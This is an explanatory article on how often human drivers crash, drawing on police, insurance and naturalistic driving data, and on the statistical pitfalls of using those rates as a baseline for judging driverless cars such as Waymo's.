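# How often human drivers crash, and how to use that figure to judge self-driving cars

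## What is counted: crashes, miles and claims

The human crash rate is the number of crashes human drivers have in a given amount of driving. Governments have long used it to track road deaths and injuries, and insurers to price policies. Since companies began running driverless cars, it has also become the usual standard for judging them. Published rates differ widely, partly because they count different things. In US police data for 2022, the rate is 1.9 per million miles if you count crashes and 3.3 if you count the vehicles involved.

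A driverless car does all the steering, braking and accelerating itself. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) adds that no human, in the car or at a remote desk, can take over the driving. Waymo, a ride-hailing company that began as Google's self-driving car project, had driven 271.3 million driverless miles in five US metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. Some of those trips ended in crashes, but a count of them means little without an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. That estimate is called the human baseline. *Exploring the Potential Safety Impact of Automated Driving Systems Using Naturalistic Data* (2026), from Virginia Tech, describes a common view that driverless cars are safe enough once they are safer than human drivers, and lists choosing a suitable human baseline among the difficulties with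 that view.

### Three records of human crashes

Nobody records every crash, so researchers use partial records: police reports, insurance claims and recordings from instrumented cars (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023, *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis*).

Police reports are the most widely used source of crash counts. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), builds two national datasets from them. One is a census of fatal crashes, and the other is a sample of all police-reported crashes, which the agency weights to estimate national totals. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts 2022* puts that year's total at 5,930,496 crashes. About 71% of them caused only property damage, 1,664,598 injured someone, and 39,221 killed someone.

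Whether a crash gets into a police database depends on the state where it happens. The reporting threshold is $1,000 of damage in California and $300 in Arizona, while in Pennsylvania a vehicle must need towing. An officer has to judge whether the damage meets the threshold. Drivers never report many crashes that do, so a police-reported rate is a minimum for the true crash rate.

Insurance claims include many crashes that are never reported to the police, and insurers record them under fairly settled rules. But claims correspond only loosely to crashes. A liability claim arises only when somebody else seeks compensation from the driver held responsible, so a driver who is rear-ended at a red light will usually have no such claim against them. One crash can also lead to several claims, such as one for a damaged car and another for an injured passenger. Insurers hold the underlying files,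 so outsiders can seldom repeat the calculation as they can with police data.

The third record comes from naturalistic driving studies, in which researchers fit cars with cameras and sensors and people drive as they normally would. The equipment can catch a scraped bumper that nobody reported, and it measures exactly how far each car went and where. But these studies are small, and the largest American one, SHRP 2, covers roughly 34 million miles. In 2021 about two vehicles were in a fatal crash for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, so the expected number in a study the size of SHRP 2 is less than one. Police data cover trillions of miles a year. An insurance dataset covers an estimated 125 billion miles. The reinsurer Swiss Re assembled it for a comparison with Waymo, in a paper that Waymo staff co-wrote.

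The best source therefore depends on the severity of the crashes being studied. Studies of deaths and serious injuries need police reports, because no other public source covers enough of these crashes. Instrumented cars are best for studying minor contact, and insurance claims are best for crashes of intermediate severity.

### Miles and vehicle years

A crash rate is a count of crashes divided by an amount of driving, which researchers call exposure. Exposure is usually measured in miles driven or insured vehicle years. One insured vehicle year is one vehicle insured for one year, or two vehicles insured for six months each.

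Miles are the standard measure of exposure for driverless cars. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, counts nearly 20 studies over the past decade that compare driverless or test vehicles with a human baseline, all using miles. It also cites the tests that actuaries apply to a measure of exposure, which should rise in proportion to expected losses and be objective and cheap to obtain and verify. Vehicle years are objective and cheap to obtain and verify, since an insurer knows exactly how long each policy ran. They are less proportional to expected losses, because a car that spends the year in a garage counts the same as one that covers 30,000 miles.

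Crash rates per insured vehicle year don't account for distance driven, which matters little when the vehicles being compared cover similar distances. Studies of automatic emergency braking have used these rates to compare police-reported crashes of cars that have the system with those of the same models without it. But a robotaxi drives through the day and covers far more ground in a year than a family car, so its crash rate per vehicle year could make it look dangerous simply because it drives more.

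Police and insurers generally don't measure miles, so national police-reported crash rates rely on mileage estimates that the Federal Highway Administration compiles from state and local agencies. For driverless fleets, NHTSA's Standing General Order, in force since 2021, requires companies to report crashes of their automated vehicles, including those with only slight damage, but does not require them to report mileage. An outsider can therefore work out a crash rate only for a company that chooses to publish its miles. At the end of 2025, Waymo was the only one that had done so in enough detail for researchers to use, according to the same paper, whose authors all work at Waymo.

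Vehicle years convert roughly into miles. NHTSA's *Quick Facts 2024* lists 309.3 million registered vehicles and 3.294 trillion miles driven in 2024, or about 10,650 miles per vehicle (about 10,300 for cars and light trucks alone). A hundred vehicle years is therefore a little over a million miles, so the number of claims per 100 insured vehicle years is close to the number per million miles. For example, five claims per 100 insured vehicle years is about 4.7 claims per million miles. The conversion assumes that insured cars cover the same distance as the average registered vehicle, which can be quite inaccurate for a particular group of drivers.

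### Crashes and crashed vehicles

Mistakes about the human baseline usually come from confusing the crash rate with the crashed-vehicle rate. A crash rate divides the number of crashes by the miles driven. A crashed-vehicle rate divides the number of vehicles in those crashes by the same miles, so a collision between two cars counts twice.

Scanlon and colleagues illustrate the difference between counting crashes and counting drivers who crash with an imaginary town of six cars, each driven 2,000 miles a year. Cars A and B collide, and car C runs off the road and hits a fixed object. The town has had two crashes in 12,000 miles, or one for every 6,000. But three drivers were in those crashes, so on average a driver is in a crash once every 4,000 miles.

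The gap is wider for the whole United States because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. The 5,930,496 police-reported crashes of 2022 involved 10,528,849 vehicles, an average of 1.78 per crash. The 2024 figures are similar. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) lists the numbers of crashes and miles, and the National Safety Council, an American safety non-profit, republishes the agency's estimate of the number of vehicles involved.

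| | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crashes | 5,930,496 | 6,180,241 |
| Vehicles in those crashes | 10,528,849 | 10,945,000 |
| Miles driven (millions) | 3,196,191 | 3,294,031 |
| Crashes per million miles | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Crashed vehicles per million miles | 3.3 | 3.3 |

A driverless fleet's crash rate has to be compared with the human rate of crashed vehicles per mile, because the company also divides the number of times its cars were in a crash by the miles they drove. If a human driver hits one of its cars, the company counts one crashed vehicle and only its own car's miles. The national mileage total includes the miles of both cars, so dividing national crashes by national miles counts a two-car crash once but includes both cars' miles.

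Waymo gives an example on its safety page. Two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, which makes one crash in 200 miles, or half a crash per 100 miles. A driverless car travels 100 miles and then collides with a car outside its fleet, for a rate of one crash per 100 miles. Comparing these rates makes the driverless car look twice as bad as the humans, although all three drivers crashed once in 100 miles.

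With real rates, this mistake can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a fleet has 2.5 police-reported crashed vehicles per million miles. It looks about a third worse than human drivers if compared with their 1.9 crashes per million miles, but about a quarter better if compared with their 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

Scanlon and colleagues found this mismatch in six earlier publications, dated from 2015 to 2024. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) has the same mismatch. It gives a human baseline of about 2.1 crashes per million miles, based on roughly 6.7 million crashes and 3.2 trillion miles. At 1.78 vehicles per crash, the same totals would give about 3.7 crashed vehicles per million miles.

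The 2023 paper was written entirely by Waymo employees, and its correction helps Waymo by raising the human rate by 78%. But anyone can repeat the division with NHTSA's totals, and Teoh and Kidd of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, had already counted vehicles rather than crashes in a 2017 study of Google's cars. The Waymo team found one dissent, a 2021 review by Young, which called the vehicle-level rate improper but, by the team's account, offered no mathematical reason. The crash rate is the right figure for how many crashes a country has to deal with, but it does not describe how often a driver has one.

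Deaths and injuries can also be counted by the number of people hurt. In 2021 the US had 1.37 deaths per 100 million miles driven and 1.96 vehicles in fatal crashes over the same distance, which is 43% more. A widely cited 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock of how far driverless cars must travel to demonstrate their safety used the death rate where it needed the vehicle rate. Counting people also makes the rate depend on the size of the fleet. When a driverless car hits a human-driven one, everyone hurt in either car is counted against the driverless car's miles alone. When two cars from the same fleet collide, the same number of injured people is spread over the miles of both. As a company put more cars on the road, more of its crashes would be between its own cars, so its rate of injured people per mile would fall even if each car crashed as often as before. The public reports under the Standing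 General Order give only the worst injury in each crash, not the number of people hurt, so nobody outside the companies can calculate that rate from them.

The national figure of 3.3 covers lorries and motorcycles as well as cars, and motorways as well as city streets. Most driverless cars so far have been ordinary passenger vehicles on city streets, so the figure is only a starting point for comparison.

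### Crashes per mile and miles between crashes

People often quote the crash rate as the distance between crashes, which is one million divided by the number of crashes per million miles. At 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, a vehicle is in a police-reported crash about once every 300,000 miles. The distance is easier for a driver to compare with a lifetime's mileage.

Miles between crashes is a worse measure than crashes per mile for comparing two drivers or two fleets. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024), a set of recommendations by researchers from universities, insurers and self-driving companies, advises presenting crashes per unit of driving. In its example, which Waymo's safety page reproduces, one driverless system goes 1 million miles between crashes, against a human baseline of 750,000, and a second goes 500,000 miles, against a baseline of 250,000. Both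 beat their baselines by 250,000 miles, so the improvements look equal, but the first system crashes 25% less often than its baseline and the second 50% less often.

The two systems are far apart in crashes per million miles. The first has 1 crash where humans have 1.33, or 25% fewer. The second has 2 where humans have 4, or 50% fewer. Over 2 million miles, the first prevents fewer than one crash and the second prevents four. Miles per gallon can mislead in the same way, because going from 10 to 20 saves much more fuel over a given distance than going from 30 to 40.

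Averaging the distances between crashes can also be misleading. Suppose two drivers cover the same mileage, and one crashes every 100,000 miles while the other crashes every 900,000. The average of the two distances is 500,000 miles. But if each drives 900,000 miles, they will have ten crashes in 1.8 million miles, or one every 180,000. Averaging their crash rates gives the correct answer because, at equal mileage, each driver's rate is proportional to their number of crashes. If a fleet has had no crashes of some severe kind, its rate for that kind is zero, but its distance between such crashes is undefined.

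## How often ordinary drivers crash

An ordinary American driver is in a crash of any severity about once every 5 years, a crash that police record about once every 28 years, and a fatal crash about once every 5,600 years. A human crash rate therefore depends on how severe a crash must be to count.

The figures for slight contact come from instrumented cars. Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* gives a rate for ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. *Automated Vehicle Crash Rate Comparison Using Naturalistic Data* (Blanco, Atwood and colleagues, 2016) gives one for the volunteers in SHRP 2, the large American naturalistic driving study. The police-reported rates use the 2024 totals from NHTSA and the National Safety Council. They can be corrected using the estimate of how many crashes are missing from police files in *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019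 (Revised)* (Blincoe, Miller and colleagues, 2023).

Each row of the table counts vehicles, so it shows how often one driver is in that kind of event. The figures in years are based on driving 10,650 miles a year, the national average per registered vehicle.

| Event | Whose driving | Per million miles | Miles between events | Years between events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any contact | Ride-hail drivers, San Francisco, 2016–18 | 64.9 | 15,400 | 1.4 |
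| Any contact except harmless kerb strikes | SHRP 2 volunteers, weighted by age | 20.2 | 49,500 | 4.6 |
| Contact with a meaningful risk of injury | Ride-hail drivers, San Francisco, 2016–18 | 11.8 | 85,000 | 8 |
| Any damage or injury, reported or not | All US vehicles, 2024, corrected | 7.3 | 137,000 | 13 |
| Crash serious enough for a police report, filed or not | SHRP 2 volunteers, weighted by age | 5.8 | 172,000 | 16 |
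| Police-reported crash | All US vehicles, 2024 | 3.3 | 301,000 | 28 |
| Injury crash, reported or not | All US vehicles, 2024, corrected | 1.4 | 730,000 | 69 |
| Police-reported injury crash | All US vehicles, 2024 | 0.93 | 1.1 million | 100 |
| Crash with a serious or fatal injury | US cars and light trucks off the freeways, 2022 | 0.11 | 9.2 million | 860 |
| Fatal crash | All US vehicles, 2024 | 0.017 | 59 million | 5,600 |

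The rows cover different drivers as well as different events. Ride-hail drivers in a dense city meet more traffic per mile than volunteers scattered across the country, so part of the drop from 64.9 to 20.2 comes from where the two groups drove.

### Every contact: ride-hail drivers in San Francisco

The highest rate in the table comes from a study that the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI), the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, General Motors (GM) and Cruise ran between 2016 and 2018. Cruise, GM's self-driving subsidiary, was preparing to run driverless cars in San Francisco. Ride-hail drivers covered 5.6 million miles in the city, excluding some fast roads, such as those with limits above 35 mph. They crashed once every 15,414 miles, or 64.9 times per million miles.

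National data could not have produced such a rate. UMTRI's *Groundbreaking new approach to generating human-driver benchmarks* explains that the national crash files describe the kind of place where a crash happened, but the mileage figures lack that detail.

Two teams looked for crashes using different equipment. Michigan had the larger fleet, and its cars belonged to Maven, a GM subsidiary. Virginia Tech's cars had more precise instruments, and some belonged to their drivers. Scanlon and colleagues report that crashes were detected using both driving records and insurance information, with sudden movements of the car flagging possible crashes.

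Some cars belonged to both fleets, so a crash that appears in only one team's record of those cars is a known miss for the other. Cruise built a statistical model that used this overlap to combine the counts and correct for crashes that either team had missed. The model sorts the miles and crashes into three groups: cars that only Michigan monitored, cars that only Virginia Tech monitored, and cars that both did. It assumes that crashes follow a Poisson distribution, the standard description of rare events that happen independently at a steady average rate. The rate of 64.9 crashes per million miles is therefore an estimate, not a direct count. Over 5.6 million miles, it amounts to about 364 crashes.

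Most of those crashes were slight. The researchers graded each one by severity, and Cruise then kept only the crashes it described as having a meaningful risk of injury, which were those above the lowest grade. The cut-off was about 5 mph, which suited what the Michigan recorders could measure, but any collision with a pedestrian or cyclist automatically went into the top grades. The Michigan fleet had 60 such crashes and the Virginia Tech fleet had 6, for a rate of 11.76 per million miles, or one every 85,027 miles. This is 18% of the rate for all crashes. The two detection systems agreed on these harder impacts, so this rate needed no correction for missed crashes and is more reliable than the rate for all crashes.

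In 2022, San Francisco police recorded 4.0 vehicles in injury crashes per million miles on ordinary streets. That is about a third of Cruise's figure, which includes crashes that risked injury but hurt no one.

Cruise also estimated how often human drivers have crashes that are mainly their fault. It halved the total crash rate rather than assigning blame crash by crash, reasoning that most crashes involve two vehicles and that one driver usually bears the main responsibility. This gave 32.45 crashes per million miles, or one every 30,829 miles. Half is probably a little low. Crashes nationally involve about 1.8 vehicles on average, so if one driver is mainly to blame in each, a driver in a crash is mainly to blame about 56% of the time (1 divided by 1.8). Cruise found a share slightly above 50% in the Virginia Tech part of the data, which is consistent with this estimate. Halving is still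 a rough assumption, and it doesn't account for whether ride-hail drivers cause more or less than their share.

Cruise had a stake in the result, since it meant to compare its own cars with this human baseline, and a high human rate would make them look better. Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo and so had a similar interest in a high human rate, could not tell how hard a contact had to be for the study to count it. They started from police reports, added unreported crashes, and estimated 10.5 to 17.6 crashed vehicles per million miles on San Francisco's streets. The ride-hail rate is about four to six times that. They left open whether their corrections were too small or the study had counted slighter contact. Slighter contact probably accounts for much of the gap, because the rate for harder impacts, 11.76, falls inside their range.

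### SHRP 2: 3,500 drivers in their own cars

SHRP 2, named after the second Strategic Highway Research Program, is a better guide to ordinary driving than the San Francisco study because its participants drove their own cars on their usual trips, in six parts of the United States. More than 3,500 people took part, mostly between 2012 and 2014. When the car's sensors detected a violent movement or the driver pressed a button, trained analysts reviewed the recording of the moments before and after and decided whether there had been a crash.

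The analysts sorted crashes into four levels, which the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute (2016) sets out in its summary of the work by Blanco and colleagues:

- Level 1 covers crashes with an airbag deployment, a rollover, a tow, an injury that would need a doctor, or a change of speed above 20 mph.
- Level 2 covers less severe crashes that a driver would be expected to report, with at least $1,500 of damage as judged from the video, or a hard enough jolt.
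- Level 3 covers contact with minimal damage. It takes in most departures from the road, and kerb strikes that could have ended worse without the kerb.
- Level 4 covers a tyre clipping a kerb with little or no risk. Blanco and colleagues left these out, on the ground that most drivers would not call them crashes.

Level 3 crashes make up most of the total. A slide deck by the same team (Blanco, Atwood and colleagues), in *Safety on City Streets*, lists 120 crashes at Level 1, 179 at Level 2 and 633 at Level 3 in about 34 million miles. About 60% of the Level 3 crashes were road departures, so many of the crashes counted in the overall SHRP 2 rate involved no other vehicle and no damage worth an insurance claim.

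The raw rate was 26.8 crashes per million miles, but the volunteers were not representative of American drivers because the organisers had deliberately recruited many young and many old people, who crash more. Drivers aged 16 to 24 made up 37% of participants but 12% of licensed drivers nationally. Those aged 40 to 54 made up 12% of participants but 28% of licensed drivers.

Weighting corrects for the difference in age between participants and licensed drivers. It multiplies each age group's crashes and miles by the group's share of licensed drivers divided by its share of participants. The youngest group made up 12% of licensed drivers and 37% of participants, so its weight is 0.32, and three of its crashes count as roughly one. Drivers aged 40 to 54 made up 28% of licensed drivers and 12% of participants, so their weight is 2.33. *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash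 Rates with National Rates* (Goodall, 2021) lists the weights and the resulting rates with 95% confidence intervals, which are the ranges of true rates compatible with the number of crashes seen.

| SHRP 2 crashes per million miles | Raw | Weighted by age |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 to 3 | 26.8 (23.9–30.1) | 20.2 (17.7–23.0) |
| Levels 1 and 2 ("police-reportable") | 8.2 (6.9–9.7) | 5.8 (4.7–7.0) |
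| Known police report | 1.4 (0.9–2.0) | 0.9 (0.5–1.5) |

Without the weights, the estimated human crash rate is a third too high. Goodall points out that Teoh and Kidd's 2017 study of Google's cars appears to have used unweighted SHRP 2 data, which would have made the cars look better against human drivers. Google commissioned the analysis by Blanco and colleagues, but they published the lower, weighted rate alongside the unweighted one.

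The 20.2 figure covers all driving, including driving while drunk, tired or looking at a phone. *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2021) derives from it a rate of 13.5 for sober, attentive drivers. The 20.2 figure also reflects the cars and roads of more than ten years ago, but no later American study of this kind is as large as the one it comes from.

### Crashes, injuries and deaths in police files

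Rates from police files are much lower, because the files leave out most minor contact. The National Safety Council lists NHTSA's estimates for 2024, the latest year with complete figures, by severity, with separate counts of crashes, vehicles and people. The rates below are those estimates divided by the miles driven that year. They are per 100 million miles, the usual unit for deaths, so dividing them by 100 gives rates per million miles.

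| 2024, per 100 million miles | Crashes | Vehicles involved | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reported crashes | 188 | 332 | – |
| Injury crashes | 51 | 93 | 74 injured |
| Fatal crashes | 1.10 | 1.69 | 1.19 killed |

According to the vehicles column, a driver is in a police-reported injury crash once every 1.1 million miles. The people column is lower for injury crashes because many vehicles in those crashes carry nobody who is hurt, as when a driver injures a cyclist but is unharmed.

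In nearly half of police-reported crashes, a passenger vehicle is towed or someone outside a vehicle, such as a pedestrian, is injured. NHTSA's *Overview of the 2024 Crash Investigation Sampling System* (2025) estimates that there were 2.88 million such crashes, or 0.87 per million miles, counting each crash once, however many vehicles were involved.

The national rate of 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles counts everyone killed on the roads, so it should not be read as a car driver's own chance of being killed. TRIP's *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026), from an American transport research group, shows that pedestrians and cyclists were 21% of those killed in 2025. Motorcyclists were another 16%, although motorcycles cover only 0.7% of the miles. In 2024, 0.78 people inside passenger cars died per 100 million miles, compared with 28 motorcyclists. That year therefore has three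 defensible figures: a car is in a fatal crash about every 59 million miles, someone on the roads dies every 84 million miles, and someone inside a car dies every 128 million miles that cars cover.

The death rate per 100 million miles rose from 1.11 in 2019 to 1.34 in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, when Americans drove 11% fewer miles and 7% more people died. It has fallen since 2021. NHTSA's early estimate for 2025, reported in CCJ's *Traffic fatalities trend down in 2025*, is 36,640 deaths, about 6.7% fewer than in 2024, and TRIP puts the rate at 1.10. For the first half of 2026, NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* describes the second-lowest fatality rate in US history. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* gives 16,750 deaths, or a rate of 1.02, down from 1.05 in the first half of 2025. A half-year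 rate should not be compared with a full-year one, since the 2025 rate was 1.05 for the first half and 1.10 for the whole year.

Between 2022 and 2024, the death rate fell 11%, from 1.34 to 1.19 per 100 million miles, while police-reported crashes rose 4%. The number of people injured per 100 million miles barely moved, from 75 to 74, and NHTSA says the drop in injuries between 2023 and 2024 was not statistically significant. Because the death rate fell while the crash rate changed little, a baseline for fatal crashes goes out of date faster than one for crashes in general.

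### Crashes that never reach the police

Blincoe and colleagues produced the most widely used estimate of how many crashes are missing from police records, in a study published by NHTSA. They estimated that 14.2 million crashes happened in 2019 and that 7.5 million of them (53.2%) were not in police records. The missing share depends heavily on how severe the crash is.

| Crashes in 2019 | In police records | Not in police records | Share missed |
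|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage only | 4,390,169 | 6,503,550 | 59.7% |
| Injury | 2,223,724 | 1,042,663 | 31.9% |
| Fatal | 33,621 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 6,647,514 | 7,546,213 | 53.2% |

The estimate starts from a telephone survey that NHTSA commissioned. In late 2009 and early 2010, interviewers spoke to about 2,300 households where the respondent had been in a crash during the previous year. They asked what the damage was, who was hurt, and whether anyone had told the police or an insurer. In the survey, 35.8% of the vehicles damaged in crashes without injury were never reported to the police.

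That share is well below 59.7%, and the difference comes from insurance claims. Blincoe and colleagues found many more damaged vehicles in claims than either the survey or the police data implied. They judged the claims more accurate than telephone answers, which rely on memory, and raised their estimate of unreported crashes accordingly. The crashes missing from police data include some that drivers reported but that fell below the state's damage threshold, which is as high as $3,000 in Hawaii and Vermont.

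For injury crashes, the survey asked in detail only about the respondent's own injuries. The 2023 report added injured passengers, which multiplied the unreported injuries by 1.51 and raised the unreported share from about a quarter to 31.9%. By its estimates, police miss about a third of people with minor injuries, 27% of those with moderate injuries and 6% of those with serious ones. The authors assume that police miss no one who is critically hurt or killed.

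Dividing a police-reported crash rate by the share of crashes that police record corrects for the unrecorded ones. If 32% of injury crashes are missing from police files, the reported rate has to be divided by 0.68. For example, if there were 100 injury crashes and police recorded 68, dividing 68 by 0.68 gives the full 100. Adding 32% to 68 is a natural mistake and gives only about 90.

For 2024, the correction runs as follows:

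- Injury crashes involved 0.93 vehicles per million miles. Dividing by 0.68 gives 1.37, or one every 730,000 miles.
- Crashes with only property damage involved 2.37 vehicles per million miles. The police record 40.3% of them, and dividing by 0.403 gives 5.9.
- Fatal crashes need no correction and add 0.017.

Including crashes not reported to police, about 7.3 vehicles crash per million miles driven, or one every 137,000 miles. Police records alone give a rate of 3.3 per million miles. The National Safety Council's 2024 estimate, which also includes unreported crashes, is 23.3 million vehicles, or 7.1 per million miles.

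The correction is uncertain because the survey behind it is more than fifteen years old, and Blincoe and colleagues say that police practice, insurance cover, repair costs and mobile phones can all change what people report. Police also misjudge injuries. After checking against medical data, Blincoe and colleagues counted 2.22 million police-recorded injury crashes in 2019. NHTSA's usual count, which relies on what the officer wrote down, was 1.68 million in 2024. Dividing the officers' count by 0.68, as above, therefore probably still leaves the injury rate too low.

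Other estimates of the share of crashes missing from police records vary widely. Blanco and colleagues set out a low, a moderate and a high case. The low case uses the telephone survey's figures without adjustment, with 15% of injury crashes and 35% of damage-only crashes missing. Applied to 2024, it gives about 4.8 vehicles in crashes per million miles. The high case comes from SHRP 2, where the researchers knew of a police report for only 34 of the 120 Level 1 crashes and 12 of the 179 less severe Level 2 crashes. That would mean police records miss 72% of Level 1 crashes and 93% of Level 2 crashes. Blanco and colleagues called the low case a likely underestimate and the high case a likely overestimate.

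The high case is hard to believe because the researchers relied on participants to tell them about police reports, and some evidently did not. At the national rate of 3.3 vehicles in police-reported crashes per million miles, 34 million miles of driving should have produced over 110 reports, but the researchers knew of 46. The volunteers may have been somewhat safer than average, but their other crash rates don't suggest it. Scanlon and colleagues applied both corrections to cars and light trucks off the freeways. They got 8.9 vehicles per million miles with the unreported shares from Blincoe and colleagues, and 19.8 with the SHRP 2 share of 84% for damage-only crashes. A human crash rate that includes minor crashes is therefore uncertain by about a factor of two.

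Uncertainty shrinks as crashes get worse, though perhaps less than the 6% figure for serious injuries suggests. San Francisco's health department matched hospital records against police reports. Among people with severe injuries, it found no city police report for 39% of vehicle occupants, 33% of cyclists and 28% of pedestrians. The department counted any visit to a trauma centre as severe, so its figures and the 6% do not measure quite the same thing. Still, the gap is large enough that a zero or near-zero correction for unreported serious injuries seems too low.

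### Freeways, streets and cities

All the national rates mix freeway miles with miles on other roads, which Scanlon and colleagues call surface streets. Their 2022 totals for cars and light trucks make it possible to separate the two by subtraction.

| Cars and light trucks, 2022 | Vehicles in police-reported crashes | Miles driven (millions) | Per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| All roads | 9,685,661 | 2,822,666 | 3.43 |
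| Surface streets | 8,768,951 | 2,140,140 | 4.10 |
| Freeways (the remainder) | 916,710 | 682,526 | 1.34 |

Drivers are in police-reported crashes about three times as often per mile on surface streets (once every 244,000 miles) as on freeways (once every 745,000 miles). Surface streets have junctions, parked cars, pedestrians and crossing traffic. A commuter who drives mostly on freeways can therefore have a much lower crash rate than an equally skilled neighbour who drives only in town.

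The national freeway figure includes long rural stretches, and city freeways can have much higher crash rates. The same subtraction gives 2.3 to 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in the counties around Los Angeles, San Francisco and Phoenix. Sources differ in which roads they class as freeways, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than the exact ratio. In later work on freeways, Scanlon and colleagues found 2.4 vehicles in injury crashes per million freeway miles in Atlanta, the highest of the cities they studied, and 0.7 in Phoenix.

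Differences between cities are harder to measure from police data, because cities record crashes differently. On surface streets in 2022, Los Angeles County had 3.4 vehicles in police-reported crashes per million miles, below the national 4.1, but its rate for injury crashes was 1.54, above the national 1.21. The overall rate is probably low because California does not require local police to send damage-only crashes to the state database, and some forces send only part of theirs or none. In San Francisco, 68% of the vehicles in recorded crashes were in crashes that injured someone, against 29% nationally, so many minor crashes must be missing from the database. Injury crashes give a fairer comparison between places, and on that measure San Francisco's rate of 4.0 is more than three times the national rate.

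Instrumented cars avoid the problem because the same sensors record crashes wherever the car goes. Goodall used SHRP 2 to measure how often drivers were struck from behind, a type of crash that depends heavily on the surrounding traffic. Across all roads, it happened 3.6 times per million miles (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 4.3). In business and industrial districts, the rate was 7.6 (6.1 to 9.4). It was similar in areas the study classed as urban, at 6.6, but the volunteers drove so few miles there that the interval ran from 2.0 to 16.0.

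## How often drivers make insurance claims

An insured American car has a claim for its own crash damage about once every 17 to 22 years, while the average vehicle is in a police-reported crash about once every 28 years. Whether a crash leads to a claim depends partly on the owner's policy, the repair bill and state law.

### How a crash becomes a claim

An American car policy bundles several types of coverage, and each produces its own claims. NAIC's *2022/2023 Auto Insurance Database Report* (2025), from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the association of state regulators, defines the types that matter most for crash rates:

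- Collision coverage pays for damage to the policyholder's own car when it overturns or hits another vehicle or a stationary object, whoever was at fault.
- Property damage liability coverage pays for damage that the policyholder causes to other people's vehicles and property.
- Bodily injury liability coverage pays for injuries to other people for which the policyholder is legally liable.

Suppose Ann runs into the back of Ben's car. Ann claims for her own car under her collision coverage. Ben claims for his car under Ann's property damage liability coverage, and if he and his passenger are hurt, they claim under her bodily injury liability coverage. One crash can therefore produce claims under three types of coverage, all on Ann's policy.

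Ben could instead claim under his own collision coverage and let his insurer recover the money from Ann's. The crash would then produce a collision claim on each policy. Such recoveries offset 14% of what insurers paid out on collision claims in the five years to March 2024, according to *2024 Executive Insights* (2024) from Verisk, a company that compiles insurers' data.

Many crashes never lead to a claim. Collision coverage has a deductible, the amount the policyholder pays before the insurer pays anything. *Collision coverage* (2025), a fact sheet from the Highway Loss Data Institute, gives the typical deductible as between $251 and $500. An owner with a $500 deductible gains nothing by claiming for a $400 dent. Minor crashes are far more common than severe ones, so if every dent led to a claim, the smallest payments would probably be the most numerous. But in 2024 only 8.0% of collision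 payments were under $1,000, while 11.7% were between $1,000 and $1,999.

Some owners also pay for repairs that a claim would cover, because a claim can raise their premium. Insurers such as Allstate (2026), a large American company, sell options that stop a customer's premium from rising just because of an accident. Insurers have no record of the claims that owners decide not to make, so the number is uncertain.

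Other owners have no coverage to claim on. The law does not require collision coverage, although lenders usually do until the car loan is repaid. Outside Texas, NAIC counted about 159 million car years of collision coverage and 210 million of liability coverage in 2022, so roughly a quarter of insured cars had no collision coverage. About one driver in seven had no insurance at all that year, according to ConsumerAffairs' *How many car insurance claims are filed each year?* (2026), ranging from 3.1% in New Jersey to 29.4% in Mississippi. When an uninsured driver causes a crash, it enters insurers' data only if the victim claims on their own policy.

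Hitting an animal falls under comprehensive coverage, which also pays for theft and hail damage, rather than collision coverage. Verisk puts animal strikes at 0.44 claims per 100 insured vehicle years, about a tenth of the collision claim rate.

Injury claims also depend on state law. *Auto insurance*, an overview by Huang from the Highway Loss Data Institute, lists 17 states where insurers sell no-fault coverage, which pays for the policyholder's own injuries regardless of who caused the crash. Some of these states also bar injured people from suing the other driver unless their losses pass a threshold, which keeps many injuries out of the bodily injury liability figures. Michigan also restricts claims for damaged cars. A driver who damages someone else's car there owes at most $3,000, and only for damage that the owner's collision insurance does not cover.

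### From vehicle years to miles

The Highway Loss Data Institute has records from insurers with more than 85% of the American market for private cars. Its fact sheet *Collision coverage* (2025), which compares types of vehicle, gives its latest collision claim frequency as 5.9 claims per 100 insured vehicle years for cars, pickups and SUVs from the 2022 to 2024 model years. That is about one claim every 17 insured vehicle years.

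Six years earlier, the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Collision coverage* (2019) gave 7.3 claims per 100 insured vehicle years for 2016 to 2018 models, or one per vehicle every 14 years. The frequency has since fallen by 19%, while the average payment per claim has risen from $6,005 to $10,267.

At 10,300 miles a year, the average for American cars and light trucks, the 2025 figure converts into miles as follows:

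- 100 vehicle years × 10,300 miles = 1.03 million miles.
- 1.03 million miles ÷ 5.9 claims = one claim every 175,000 miles.
- 5.9 claims ÷ 1.03 = 5.7 claims per million miles.

That average is probably too low for nearly new cars, which owners generally drive further than old ones. If the 2022 to 2024 models covered 13,000 miles a year, for example, the same 5.9 claims would mean one every 220,000 miles, or 4.5 per million. Swiss Re's comparison of liability claims per million miles for Waymo and human drivers also relies on estimated mileage for the human drivers.

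Mileage can have a large effect on how often a type of car has claims. Small sports cars have 52% of the average collision claim frequency, or about 3.1 claims per 100 vehicle years, while four-door microcars have 149%, or about 8.8. Sports cars probably don't attract the most careful drivers. *Property damage liability coverage* (Highway Loss Data Institute, 2025) attributes their low rate of property damage claims to their covering fewer miles than other cars of similar age.

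Claim rates also change from year to year as people drive more or less. The regulators' data show 4.6 collision claims per 100 car years in 2020, when the pandemic kept many cars parked, and 5.3 in 2022.

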